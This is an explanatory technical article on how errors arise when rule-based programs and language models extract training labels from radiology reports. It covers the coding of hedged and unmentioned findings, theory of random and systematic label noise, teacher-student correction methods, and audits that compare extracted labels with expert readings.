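# Error propagation when language models extract training labels from expert free-text records

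## How an expert's written record becomes a training label

Label extraction converts free text, written by an expert in the course of work, into fixed values from which a computer program can learn. These texts, here called records, include radiology reports, court decisions and maintenance logs. Hospitals, courts and engineering firms hold millions of them, written for a referring doctor, the parties to a case or the next shift. A model that is to detect fractures on X-rays, however, needs thousands of X-rays, each tagged "fracture" or "no fracture". Experts could examine every image again and tag it, but their time is scarce, and the record already contains an expert's opinion. Developers therefore use a program called the labeler, today often a large language model, to extract labels from the records. The value the labeler assigns to one question about one record is an extracted label,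 and the model that learns from such labels is the downstream model.

Most of the measured evidence comes from radiology, where hospitals store each image with its report, so the example and figures below are medical. Pipelines in law and engineering use similar steps, but their error rates may differ.

### One report, from X-ray to training label

A 71-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with fever and breathlessness, and a doctor orders a chest X-ray. The radiologist sees fluid around the right lung (a pleural effusion), no air between the lung and the chest wall (a pneumothorax), a hazy patch at the base of the left lung that might be an infection, and a rib that broke and healed years ago. The rib has nothing to do with the fever. The radiologist dictates:

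> Moderate right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. Opacity at the left base, possibly pneumonia.

The radiologist stated the effusion plainly, negated the pneumothorax, and hedged the pneumonia with wording that expresses doubt. The fracture is an unmentioned finding because the radiologist saw it but did not write it down.

Some years later, a research team wants labels for these four findings across the hospital's archive. It sends each report to a language model with a prompt that lists the findings, defines the permitted answers and fixes the format of the reply. *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (Kreutzer, Caselitz and colleagues, 2025) includes such a prompt for reports on X-rays of the collarbone, elbow and thumb. OpenAI's GPT-4o filled in a template in JSON, a plain-text format of named fields, with "true",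 "false" or "uncertain" for 25 to 29 findings per report. "True" required a confirmed finding without hedging. "Uncertain" covered phrases such as "possibly" and "cannot be ruled out". "False" covered findings that the report explicitly denied or didn't mention. Under these rules, the invented report yields "true" for effusion, "false" for pneumothorax, "uncertain" for pneumonia and "false" for fracture.

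An ordinary image classifier learns from zeros and ones, so a short script converts the answers to those values. Kreutzer and colleagues changed every "uncertain" to "true" for one set of models and to "false" for another. With the first choice, the woman's X-ray enters training with the values 1, 0, 1, 0. Those values don't show that one zero comes from a sentence and the other from the lack of one.

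In training, a neural network receives the image and outputs a probability *p* for each finding. A penalty measures how far the probabilities are from the labels, and training adjusts the network to reduce it. The usual penalty, binary cross-entropy, is −log *p* for a finding labelled 1 and −log(1 − *p*) for a finding labelled 0. Suppose the network already detects the healed fracture and gives it a probability of 0.9, but the label is 0. The penalty is about 2.3, whereas a probability of 0.1 would have given a penalty of only about 0.1, so training moves the network away from the right answer. One such image has little effect among 100,000, but if radiologists habitually leave out healed rib fractures, all of those images move the network in the same direction.

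### Three points where error enters

Errors can enter when an expert records a case, when a language model extracts a label from the record, and when a model is trained on that label. Each step needs a different kind of check.

An expert may overlook a finding, misjudge it or leave it out of the record. In the example of the healed rib, only re-examining the image can reveal the error, because the report does not mention a fracture.

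When turning a record into a label, the labeler may miss the "no" before "pneumothorax" or take "possibly pneumonia" for a firm diagnosis. It may also be given only part of the text. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, drew their labels from the "impression", the short summary section, in the 83.2% of about 228,000 reports that had one. In those reports, a finding that the radiologist described only in the longer "findings" section therefore counts as unmentioned. A person can check for such errors with little effort by reading the same record and filling in the same form. Many published accuracy figures for labelers come from this kind of check. Kreutzer and colleagues found 98.6% of 61,488 extracted labels correct, but only 71% to 86% of reports had every label correct, depending on the joint and the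 hospital.

After the labels are extracted, hedges are converted to 0 or 1, and a network is trained on the results, including any mistakes. The network may average out scattered errors, or it may learn a consistent error as a pattern. Finding out which has happened requires reference labels to check against, and these must come from experts who examined the images. The cleanest design is to train two networks on the same images, one with extracted labels and one with reference labels, and test both on images that experts have read. Kreutzer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not make this comparison, so the effect of GPT-4o's mistakes on their image models is unknown.

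Training can also remove error. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes a Stanford collection of 224,316 chest X-rays labeled by a rule-based program. The researchers had radiologists read the images from 500 test studies and scored both the extracted labels and the trained network against those readings. On four of five findings, the network did at least as well as the labels would have done if every "uncertain" label had been resolved correctly, so it had evidently not reproduced some of the program's mistakes.

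Testing the network against other extracted labels takes the least work, but it can miss errors from any source. If the network overlooks the healed rib and the test label is also 0, the test counts the network's answer as correct. Irvin and colleagues raised this objection to ChestX-ray14, then the most common benchmark for chest X-ray models, whose test labels came from an automatic labeler.

### The basic measures, on a thousand X-rays

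Suppose a hospital labels 1,000 chest X-rays for rib fracture. A panel of experts examines the images and finds 70 fractures, 50 of which the radiologists had written down. The labeler marks 60 records as positive, and 40 of those report a fracture.

Prevalence is the share of cases in which the finding is truly present, here 70 in 1,000, or 7%. The other measures here judge the labeler against the text. Sensitivity is the share of positive records that the labeler marks positive, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of negative records that it marks negative, here 930 of 950, or 97.9%. Positive predictive value is the share of positive labels that are right, here 40 of 60, and the F1 score is the harmonic mean of this value and sensitivity, here 0.73. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. The labeler and a human reader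 agree on 97% of the records and would agree on 89.6% by chance, so kappa is (0.97 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896), or 0.71. The 97% is less impressive than it looks, because a labeler that marked every record "no fracture" would reach 95%.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to a model that outputs a score instead of a yes or no. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Pairing each of the 70 X-rays that show a fracture with each of the 930 that don't gives 65,100 pairs. If the image model gives the fracture X-ray the higher score in 58,590 of them, its AUC is 0.90. Guessing would give 0.50.

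Judged against the images, the same labels have a sensitivity of 57% rather than 80%, because the labeler marked 40 of the 70 real fractures. This figure assumes that none of its false alarms matches an unrecorded fracture.

In *Deep learning to automate the labelling of head MRI datasets*, Wood, Kafiabadi and colleagues (2021) tested a report labeler on real data from a London hospital, using one set of reference labels that neuroradiologists made from the reports and another made from the scans. For abnormalities of the blood vessels, the labeler's AUC was 0.956 against the reports and 0.883 against the scans, and its sensitivity fell from 90% to 81%. For encephalomalacia, a permanent loss of brain tissue, the AUC fell from 0.977 to 0.922. For acute stroke it barely changed, and for masses it rose slightly. Wood and colleagues attribute the difference to neuroradiologists' habits of leaving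 out minor abnormalities when a more serious one is present and tailoring reports to the doctor who requested them. A report for a dementia specialist may describe slight shrinkage of the brain that a report for a vascular surgeon omits. Each image test set held only 100 scans, about half of them positive by design, so the results are more useful for comparing categories than for predicting error rates in an ordinary archive.

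### Four label states, stored as two

Irvin and colleagues labeled each finding positive if the radiologist reported it as present, negative if the radiologist ruled it out, uncertain if the report left the matter open, and blank if the report did not mention it. The invented report contains one finding of each kind. The uncertain label covers both a radiologist's doubt and ambiguous wording such as "heart size is stable," which fits a normal heart and an enlarged one equally well.

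For some findings, far more reports are labeled blank than anything else. *CheXbert* (Smit, Jain and colleagues, 2020) gives the counts for 190,460 Stanford reports. For fracture, 3.87% were positive, 1.03% negative, 0.26% uncertain and 94.85% blank. Radiologists seldom write "no fracture" on a chest X-ray report. They write "no pneumothorax" more often, and for that finding 25% of reports were negative and 64% blank. Irvin and colleagues had earlier merged blank with negative in their summary of the dataset, where fracture appears as 95.87% negative. By the later counts, about 99% of those negatives are reports that don't mention fracture.

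Reducing the four states (positive, negative, uncertain and unmentioned) to two requires deciding how to treat uncertain and unmentioned findings. Researchers still use the names that Irvin and colleagues introduced for three ways of handling uncertain labels. U-Ones changes them to 1, U-Zeros changes them to 0, and U-Ignore leaves them out of the loss. Unmentioned findings usually become 0 without discussion. *Prospective clinical indication, post-hoc report leakage, and fusion design* (2026) is unusually explicit about both choices. Its main rule changes positive and uncertain to 1, and negative and unmentioned to 0.

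With language models, some of the merging of distinct label states now happens in the prompt. The prompt in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) assigns −1 to uncertain findings and 0 to findings the report does not mention. In *GreenRFM* (2026), −1 covers both ambiguous reports and reports that lack the information. In both cases, two states share a code, and separating them later requires running the labeler again.

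In *RadPRISM*, Drexel, Fritzsche and colleagues (2026) recorded findings from 203,602 chest examinations in Munich as present, absent, ambiguous or unmentioned, and chose the training labels afterwards. They labeled ambiguous findings positive and left unmentioned ones unlabeled, unless the radiologist had described more than 65% of the other abnormalities on the list. In that case, they assumed the radiologist had considered the unmentioned abnormality and found it absent, and labeled it 0.

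Applied to the invented report, the rules give these values:

| Rule | Effusion (stated) | Pneumothorax (negated) | Pneumonia (hedged) | Fracture (unmentioned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Ones | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| U-Zeros | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| U-Ignore | 1 | 0 | left out | 0 |
| Separate code for hedges, silence as 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| One code for hedges and silence | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Silence unlabeled | 1 | 0 | 1 | left out |
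| Silence as 0 if most other findings are described | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row shows a limit of the Munich exception. If the list held only these four findings, the exception would label the fracture absent, because the radiologist described the other three. But if every unmentioned finding stays unlabeled, some findings may have few labels to train on. Even with the exception, more than 90% of the training examples for emphysema and for fibrosis had no usable label, and both were among the findings that the Munich model recognized worst.

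### From rules to prompted language models

The first labelers searched for words. NegEx (2001) looked for a negating phrase near the name of a finding, and its early version checked only a fixed number of words past the phrase. In "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion", "pleural effusion" is too far from "clear", so the program labeled the effusion as present. *NegBio* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2017) instead parses the sentence and follows the grammatical links between words, so distance no longer matters. Compared with an enhanced version of NegEx, it raised the share of positive labels that were correct from 77.2% to 89.8% on one set of reports and from 82.8% to 94.4% on another, with little change in sensitivity.

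NegBio still misclassified "cannot exclude" as a plain negation. The CheXpert labeler of Irvin and colleagues handles such phrases by testing for uncertainty before negation. It finds every mention of a finding, classifies each one, and then combines them, ranking positive mentions above uncertain ones and uncertain ones above negative ones. On 1,000 reports that radiologists had labelled, its F1 for recognizing uncertainty about pneumothorax was 0.762, against 0.167 for the NegBio method. Peng and colleagues, who developed NegBio, counted "cannot exclude" as a positive finding, while Irvin and colleagues counted it as an uncertain one.

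Rule-based labelers handle only the wordings their developers anticipated. Smit and colleagues found that the CheXpert labeler missed "cariomegaly", a misspelling of cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), and wrongly marked a fracture as present in "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture". Their replacement, CheXbert, is a text classifier built on BERT, a language model that represents each word according to its context. They trained it first on the CheXpert labeler's output, then on about 1,000 radiologist-labelled reports, supplemented with versions machine-translated into German and back. On 687 reports from another hospital, it reached an F1 of 0.798, against 0.743 for the rules and 0.805 for a radiologist. The head-MRI labeler of Wood and colleagues also represents words according to context. Older classifiers gave "stroke" the same representation in "consistent with acute stroke" and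 "no features suggestive of acute stroke", a serious weakness in reports that list what the radiologist looked for and did not find. Once trained, the MRI labeler processed 121,556 examinations in under half an hour.

Trained classifiers need examples labelled by experts. Lamare, Olatunji and Yao (2020), in *On the diminishing return of labeling clinical reports*, found that about 6,000 hand-labelled chest X-ray reports were enough to beat rule-based programs. Labelling that many is manageable for one kind of report, but burdensome for a hospital that also wants labels for elbows, abdomens and heads. A prompted language model needs a description of each finding but no training examples. This convenience explains the recent move to language models better than accuracy does, because the accuracy comparisons are mixed. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, tested labelers on 100 reports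 that radiologists had labelled from the text. On present findings, GPT-4o had an average F1 of 0.805, against 0.695 for CheXbert and 0.674 for the CheXpert labeler. On absent findings, GPT-4o scored 0.476, below CheXbert's 0.498 and the CheXpert labeler's 0.522, although another language model, shown five worked examples, reached 0.744. Fytas, Breger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Rule-Based Insights Enhance LLMs for Radiology Report Classification?*, improved GPT-4 Turbo's labels by showing it where a rule-based program disagreed, so the rules still contained information that the language model lacked.

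F1 scores for report labelers are hard to compare across papers. Abdullah and Kim (2025), in *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies*, fine-tuned a small language model that scored 0.901, not significantly different from CheXbert's 0.905. Smit and colleagues had measured 0.798 for CheXbert on the same 687 reports. The CheXpert labeler's score is also much higher in the newer paper, so the two teams presumably calculated F1 differently. Fytas and colleagues add that the public version of CheXbert is not the one in the original paper, and that its training reports may overlap with the test set.

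CheXbert was still in use in 2026 alongside the prompted models. Drexel and colleagues chose GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight language model that runs on the hospital's own computers, so no patient data leave the building. Their software checks every reply against a strict template and repeats the request if the reply does not fit. This guarantees a permitted value in each field, though the value can still be wrong. Three radiology residents checked the model's answers for 200 reports. The median F1 across fields was 0.89, with a range from 0.71 to 0.99, and mistakes clustered in fields where the residents disagreed with each other. The residents corrected the model's answers instead of starting from an empty form, which may have inflated the agreement.

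## What theory predicts about random and systematic label errors

Two labelers with the same F1 score can have very different effects on a downstream model, because the score doesn't show which cases they mislabel. One may barely change the model, while the other leaves it unable to recognize a whole type of fracture. Statisticians have studied wrong training labels, which they call label noise, since at least the 1980s. Most of their theorems assume a very large training set and a model flexible enough to fit any pattern, so they describe what training approaches as the data grows but don't give an error rate for a particular network.

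### Three kinds of noise

*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three models of noise by what the chance of a wrong label depends on. Under symmetric noise, every label has the same chance of being wrong. Under class-conditional noise, the chance depends only on the true class. A labeler might miss 10% of fractures and report a fracture in 5% of normal X-rays, but it is as likely to miss a displaced break as a hairline crack. Under instance-dependent noise, the chance varies with the case, so the labeler may miss hairline cracks far more often than displaced breaks.

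Symmetric and class-conditional errors count as random label noise because they occur at random within each class. Instance-dependent errors are systematic label errors, or blind spots, when they are concentrated in a type of case that the downstream model can recognize.

### What random errors do to a model's scores

Let *p*(*x*) be the true probability that a case with features *x* is positive. For an X-ray, this is the share of X-rays looking just like it that really show a fracture. Let *a* be the rate at which the labeler misses positives and *b* the rate at which it marks negatives as positive. A positive label can arise in two ways. Either the case is positive and the labeler catches it, which has probability (1 − *a*)*p*(*x*), or the case is negative and the labeler raises a false alarm, which has probability *b*(1 − *p*(*x*)). Adding the two gives the formula that Poyiadzi, Twomey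 and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise*, use for class-conditional noise:

P(noisy label = 1 | *x*) = (1 − *a* − *b*) *p*(*x*) + *b*

A flexible network trained on enough of these labels will output the noisy probability on the left instead of *p*(*x*). With *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.05, it outputs 0.85 *p*(*x*) + 0.05. An X-ray with a true fracture probability of 0.90 gets a score of 0.815, one that certainly shows a fracture gets 0.90, and one that is certainly normal gets 0.05.

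The wrong scores are still in the right order as long as *a* + *b* is below 1. The formula is then a rising straight line, so an X-ray that is more likely to show a fracture still gets the higher score. AUC depends only on this order. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a paper from gamma-ray astronomy, concludes that ideal classifiers for clean and for noisy labels have the same ROC curve, and that the only difficulty is finding the right threshold. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) applies the same observation to programs that rank items.

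The threshold moves because a score of 0.5 no longer corresponds to a true probability of 0.5. Solving 0.85 *p* + 0.05 = 0.5 gives *p* = 0.53, which affects few cases. Larger and more unequal error rates move the threshold much further. In the earlier example of a thousand X-rays, the labels missed 30 of 70 real fractures and raised 20 false alarms among the other 930 images. If those errors fell at random, a score of 0.5 would correspond to a true probability of 0.87, so the model would fail to flag many probable fractures, and this problem would not be detectable from its AUC.

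Subtracting *b* from the score and dividing the result by 1 − *a* − *b* undoes the distortion, turning 0.815 back into 0.90. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) applies a correction of this kind to a trained network's output, without retraining. The correction requires knowing the error rates. To test whether the two rates differ, Poyiadzi and colleagues ask experts for cases that are equally likely to be positive or negative. Under symmetric noise, a model trained on the noisy labels should still score such a case at 0.5, whereas the rates of 0.10 and 0.05 would lower the score to 0.475. A score reliably different from 0.5 is therefore evidence that misses and false alarms occur at different rates.

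Training for rare findings can tolerate a surprisingly large number of random errors. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 X-rays show a fracture. With the same two rates, the labeler marks 900 real fractures and 4,950 normal images as positive, so 85% of its positive labels are wrong. These errors don't change the ideal ranking of the images, but the network needs many more examples to learn it.

Random label errors may do more harm when the model is restricted, for example to linear classifiers. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, cite a 2008 result by Long and Servedio in which symmetric noise alone made linear classifiers trained with a common family of loss functions perform about as well as random guessing.

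### When some cases attract more errors

Menon and colleagues replace the constants *a* and *b* with rates *a*(*x*) and *b*(*x*) that may differ from case to case, which keeps the form of the formula but changes what follows from it.

Suppose the error rate varies from case to case, but on any given case a miss is as likely as a false alarm. Menon and colleagues prove that if the rate is always below one half, the best yes-or-no decisions at a threshold of 0.5 are the same as with clean labels. But the order of the scores can change. For example, a blurred X-ray with a true probability of 0.9 and an error rate of 40% gets a score of 0.58, while a sharp one with a true probability of 0.7 and an error rate of 5% gets 0.68. Both scores are on the correct side of 0.5, but the sharp image wrongly ranks higher. Class-conditional noise, where the error rate depends only on the true label, preserves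 the order but moves the threshold.

The order also survives if errors become more frequent as cases become more ambiguous, provided that the gap between the two error rates meets another regularity condition. This is a reasonable model of a tired annotator who mostly gets the hard cases wrong. Menon and colleagues simulated this pattern with images of handwritten sixes and sevens. They removed the images that a straight boundary could not separate, then flipped labels mainly where the two digits look alike. A linear model trained on these labels correctly classified 98.7% of clean test images when 16% of the labels were flipped, 94.5% when 30% were flipped, and 68.7% when 45% were flipped.

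All these guarantees require *a*(*x*) + *b*(*x*) to be below 1 for every case. When the sum equals 1, the label carries no information about the truth. A labeler that misses every example of some subtype has *a*(*x*) = 1 for those examples, so the guarantees do not cover it, however low its average error rate is.

### Two labelers that each miss 1,000 fractures

Suppose that out of 100,000 X-rays, 9,000 show a fresh rib fracture, 1,000 show a healed one, and the rest show none. Two labelers each miss 1,000 fractures and raise no false alarms. One misses fractures at random. The other misses all the healed fractures and only those, perhaps because it misreads the words radiologists use to describe them. Assume that the images show clearly whether there is a fracture and whether it has healed.

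| | Random misses | Every healed fracture missed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the labels | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity of the labels | 100% | 100% |
| Fresh fractures labeled positive (expected number) | 8,100 of 9,000 | 9,000 of 9,000 |
| Healed fractures labeled positive (expected number) | 900 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Ideal model's score for a healed fracture | 0.9 | 0 |
| Ideal model's sensitivity at a threshold of 0.5 | 100% | 90% |

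The two labelers score the same on any overall measure of label quality, but only the random one allows the model to become more accurate than its labels. With ten times as many X-rays, the random labeler marks about 9,000 of 10,000 healed fractures positive, and the network can estimate the 0.9 rate more precisely. The other labeler marks all 10,000 negative, so more data only makes the network more confident in the wrong answer.

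In *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018) found that an image network's output resembles the mix of labels among the most similar training images, as if those neighbors were voting. If each neighbor independently has a 10% chance of a wrong label, a majority of five is wrong about 0.9% of the time, and a majority of 25 about once in six million. A larger training set supplies more close neighbors, so the majority is more likely to be right. When wrong labels are concentrated among similar images, as when an annotator marks every poodle as a cat, the neighbors agree on the wrong answer.

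Drory and colleagues changed 20% of the labels in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. When they spread the changes at random, a network still classified almost 100% of test images correctly. When they concentrated the changes in groups of similar images, accuracy fell to about 80%, roughly the share of test images outside the affected groups.

A partial blind spot can have the same effect, and a modest difference in the labeler's miss rate can determine whether the model finds all healed fractures or none. If the labeler misses 60% of them, their ideal score is 0.4, and the model misses them all at a threshold of 0.5. If the labeler misses 40%, the ideal score is 0.6 and the model finds them all. A lower threshold would still detect healed fractures that score 0.4, because normal X-rays score close to zero. No threshold helps if the labeler misses every healed fracture, because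 their ideal score is then 0.

Zhu and colleagues put a limit on what any training method can achieve. For each case, they define the relative signal strength as the noisy probability's distance from 0.5 divided by the true probability's distance from 0.5. For a clear fracture under the random labeler, it is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. In their bounds, this raises the number of labels needed for a given accuracy by a little over half. For a healed fracture under the other labeler, the ratio counts as zero because the noisy and true labels favor different answers. If such cases make up a share ε of the data, no method trained only on the noisy labels can guarantee an excess error below ε/2 on a yes-or-no question, however many records are used. Here ε is 1%, so the floor is 0.5%. The floor is half of ε because guessing at random on these cases, if they could be identified, would halve the error on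 them.

Ordinary training that ignores the noise comes close to this limit. Its excess error is guaranteed to be at most ε plus a term that shrinks as the amount of data grows. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) likewise proves a worst-case floor proportional to the noise level and finds that ordinary training is about as good as any other method. These are worst-case results, and a method that exploits known structure in the errors may do better. Without such knowledge, correcting a complete blind spot requires information from outside the extracted labels, such as reference labels from experts who examined the images.

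### A blind spot in the text may look random in the image

The example assumed that the labeler's mistakes depend on something visible in the image. This assumption matters a great deal for labels extracted from text. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) defines label noise as class-conditional when the noisy label is independent of the features given the true class. The relevant features are those the downstream model receives, which for an image model are the pixels and not the report. What follows is an inference from this definition, not a result from the paper.

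A labeling error that is systematic in the report text can be random across images of the same class. Suppose a labeler always reads "old deformity of the seventh rib" as no fracture. Suppose also that one radiologist in ten uses this wording for all rib fractures, fresh or healed, and that the hospital assigns X-rays by rota, so the image gives no clue to who will dictate the report. Every fracture then has the same 10% chance of a wrong label, and the noise is class-conditional for the image model. If instead all radiologists use the phrase only for healed fractures, the wrong labels fall only on images of healed fractures, and the image model can learn that pattern.

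The wording may also be more common at one site or in one group of patients. If the radiologist with the unusual phrase works at a children's hospital, the image model can learn to label fractures in small ribcages as normal. The same problem could occur if the radiologist's hospital has an X-ray machine that leaves a recognizable mark on its images.

A text model trained on the same reports has no such protection. Its input contains the phrase "old deformity" alongside a label of zero, whether the phrase is particular to one radiologist or to one type of fracture, so the model can copy the labeling rule directly. CheXbert was in this position while it was training on the CheXpert labeler's output. Legal models often take text as input too, but their exposure depends on which text. A model that receives only the facts of a case, with labels taken from the ruling, is closer to the image model,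 as is a model trained on sensor readings labeled with the help of maintenance logs.

By the same reasoning, the expert's omissions are more dangerous to an image model than many of the labeler's misreadings. Wood and colleagues described neuroradiologists' habit of leaving out a minor abnormality when there is also a serious one. Because the serious abnormality is visible in the scan, a network can learn that a slightly shrunken brain counts as normal when there is also a tumor, even if the labeler reads every report perfectly.

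Practical results also suggest that models can learn well from imperfect labels. In *Cross-Modal Data Programming Enables Rapid Medical Machine Learning* (Dunnmon, Ratner and colleagues, 2019), clinicians wrote an average of 14 short rules per task for reading medical reports. A statistical model weighed the rules against one another and produced a probability for each report. A neural network then learned from these probabilities with only the X-rays, CT scans or brain-wave recordings as input. Across four tasks, these models beat models trained on physician-months of hand labeling by an average of 8.5 points of AUC on a 100-point scale. They also kept improving as the researchers added unlabeled records. The theory behind the method predicts this continued improvement under certain statistical assumptions, including that most of the rules do better than chance.

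This is expected if most reading errors seem random with respect to the image. But an average over a whole test set is a weak check for blind spots, because missing a subtype that makes up 1% of cases would hardly change it. Training experiments that directly measure error inheritance are a better check.

### Using the teacher to estimate errors

Researchers who train one model on another's output would call the labeler the teacher and the downstream model the student. *Residual-as-Teacher* (Yamamoto and Wainwright, March 2026) compares the usual practice of training the student to match the teacher's answers with a method that uses the teacher to estimate the student's errors.

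Their setting has two collections of cases. The source cases come with true, if noisy, outcomes. The target cases have none, and they may contain a different mix of cases. In direct matching, the teacher learns from the source cases and predicts an answer for every target case, and the student fits those answers. The alternative method repeats four steps:

1. Compare the current student's predictions with the true outcomes on the source cases. For an ordinary numerical prediction, the residual is the prediction minus the outcome.
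2. Refit the teacher so that it predicts these residuals from the features.
3. Apply the refitted teacher to the target cases to estimate the student's error on each.
4. Move the student's target predictions against the estimated errors, and refit the student to the result, with a penalty that keeps it simple.

This can work even when the teacher halves every number it should predict. If the true value is 10, a student trained to match the teacher directly learns 5, and more target cases don't correct the error. With residuals, the teacher instead estimates the student's error. A student that starts at 0 has an error of −10, which the teacher estimates as −5, so the student moves to 5. The remaining error is −5, which the teacher estimates as −2.5, so the student moves to 7.5. After ten rounds, the student is within 0.01 of the true value, even though the teacher still halves every number.

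Yamamoto and Wainwright prove a version of this for kernel ridge regression, a method that fits smooth curves and penalizes complicated ones. Their teacher smooths too much, by an amount that stays fixed as data accumulate. The student can represent the true function, and researchers may tune its smoothing freely. Yamamoto and Wainwright construct a class of problems in which direct matching leaves an error above a positive constant, whatever the sample size or tuning. On the same problems, the residual method's error shrinks toward zero at the fastest rate any method could guarantee. In one representative case, with no shift between source and target, increasing the number of source cases tenfold cuts the residual method's mean squared error by a factor of about 4.6.

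Yamamoto and Wainwright also tested the two methods on ImageNette, a set of 13,394 photographs in ten easily distinguished classes. The source images were clean, and the target images were pixelated or otherwise distorted at five levels of severity. To make the teachers biased on purpose, they used small neural networks with only 4 or 16 units in the first layer. The student was a linear classifier, and both teacher and student used features extracted by a larger network. Across 100 random splits of the data, direct matching did slightly better when the distortion was mild, and the residual method did better when it was severe. With one of the two kinds of distortion, the residual method's advantage was much greater for the more biased teacher.

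The method needs a teacher that responds to errors, even if too weakly, as the halving teacher does. A teacher with a blind spot for healed fractures would return zero for them whatever the residuals were, so the student would get no signal for correcting its errors on those cases.

### Calibrating a language model on checked cases

In *Iterative Calibration and Learning*, a theoretical paper from September, Hu, Zhang and Simchi-Levi (2026) extend the idea to models that generate text. They assume that an exact verifier can score any answer to a set of source prompts, but that no scores are available for a set of target prompts. The algorithm adjusts a calibrated copy of the teacher and leaves the original frozen.

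In each round, the teacher starts an answer to a source prompt. At a random position, the algorithm compares the teacher's next word or word fragment with the student's alternative. It picks one of the two at random, weighted by the probabilities of a pretrained reference model. The reference model then finishes the answer, and the verifier scores it. The algorithm keeps every comparison whose answer gets the top score and discards each of the others with some probability. It uses each comparison it keeps to adjust the copy, then moves the student a step toward the adjusted copy on the target prompts.

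Hu and colleagues prove that the student converges to the best model in its class under an objective that penalizes straying from the reference model. The proof requires that the same calibration parameters be right for both source and target prompts, and that the source comparisons be varied enough to determine them all. If the calibration carries over only approximately, the guarantee gains an error term that grows with the mismatch and the length of the answer.

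Their separation theorem uses an example close to label extraction, in which a model gives a one-word verdict of 0 or 1 on each of eight target prompts. The prompts fall into two groups of four, and the student can assign only one probability to each group. The teacher is as good as the best possible model on six prompts. On the other two it slightly favors 1, although the correct answer to one of them is 0. Its expected accuracy is about 68%, higher than any student could reach. But a student trained by direct matching has an expected accuracy of 51.9%, compared with 53.1% for the best available student. This gap is small, but neither a penalty toward the reference model nor any number of additional verdicts from the uncorrected teacher would close it. The calibrated method does close it. Hu and colleagues leave tests on actual language models to future work.

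### How far this resembles a prompted labeler

The direct-matching setting in both papers is close to ordinary practice, since a hospital that trains an image model on a fixed language model's answers is matching a teacher directly. If the answers contain a bias that the image model can learn, collecting more answers will not remove it. The theorems prove that such failures exist in constructed problems, but they do not establish how often real labelers cause them.

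The corrective half applies less closely to report labeling. In the residual method, the teacher and student predict from the same features, while a report labeler uses text that the image model does not receive. The teacher must also learn to predict the student's current errors in every round, whereas a prompted language model responds to its prompt without being retrained. To use the method, a hospital would have to fine-tune the language model repeatedly or train a separate model to predict the errors.

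The calibration method's setup is a closer match, because its teacher is a language model and its example is a yes-or-no verdict. But it needs the model's probabilities for each answer and a calibrated copy with adjustable parameters, which many commercial services do not offer. The proof also represents the model with a much simpler formula than a real language model follows.

Both methods depend on a sample of cases with trustworthy answers, and that sample has to include cases from the blind spot. If healed fractures make up 1% of X-rays, a random sample of 200 contains two on average and has a 13% chance of containing none. If the answers come from an expert who reads the 200 reports, the expert can catch "old deformity" labeled as no fracture, but calibrating on those answers would not correct for findings the radiologist left out of the reports.

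## Audits of extracted labels against the text: negation, context and unclear definitions

Experts audit extracted labels by reading the same records as the labeler, answering the same questions and comparing the results. Both see only the text, so a mismatch means that one of them misread it or that they understood the question differently. The audit doesn't check whether the record itself is accurate, so a label of "no fracture" counts as correct even when the radiologist left a fracture out of the report.

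A random sample is easy to interpret but inefficient when most labels are right. If 2% of labels are wrong, an expert who checks 1,000 of them finds about 20 errors, spread over many findings. Experts can find errors with less work if a second labeler processes the same records and they review only the labels on which the two disagree. When the labelers disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is usually wrong. But this design can't detect mistakes that both labelers make, and the error rate among disputed labels is much higher than in the whole dataset.

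### 24,434 chest CT reports, labeled twice

Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, used both designs to audit CT-RATE, a large public collection of chest CT scans with reports and labels for 18 findings. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read 24,434 distinct reports and answered yes or no for each finding, producing 439,812 labels to compare with the released ones. The prompt limited the model to the findings and impression sections and ruled out inference from clinical context or general medical knowledge. The model coded hedged findings as present and unmentioned ones as absent, so the comparison can't show how well it recognizes doubt or whether it can distinguish a denied finding from an unmentioned one.

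The two sets of labels agreed on 96.4% of answers, with a kappa of 0.884. For 17 of the findings, kappa ranged from 0.811 (calcified artery walls) to 0.986 (hiatal hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest). For lymphadenopathy (abnormally enlarged lymph nodes), it was 0.309. The labelers gave the same answer for 79.4% of reports, but given how often each marked the finding present, they would have agreed on about 70% by chance. Reports that only one labeler marked positive outnumbered those that both marked positive by about three to one.

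This problem is hard to see in the overall figure, which weights all 18 findings equally. Lymphadenopathy accounts for about a third of all disagreements, yet leaving it out would raise average agreement only from 96.4% to 97.4%. A team training a network to detect enlarged lymph nodes would miss the problem if it looked only at the average.

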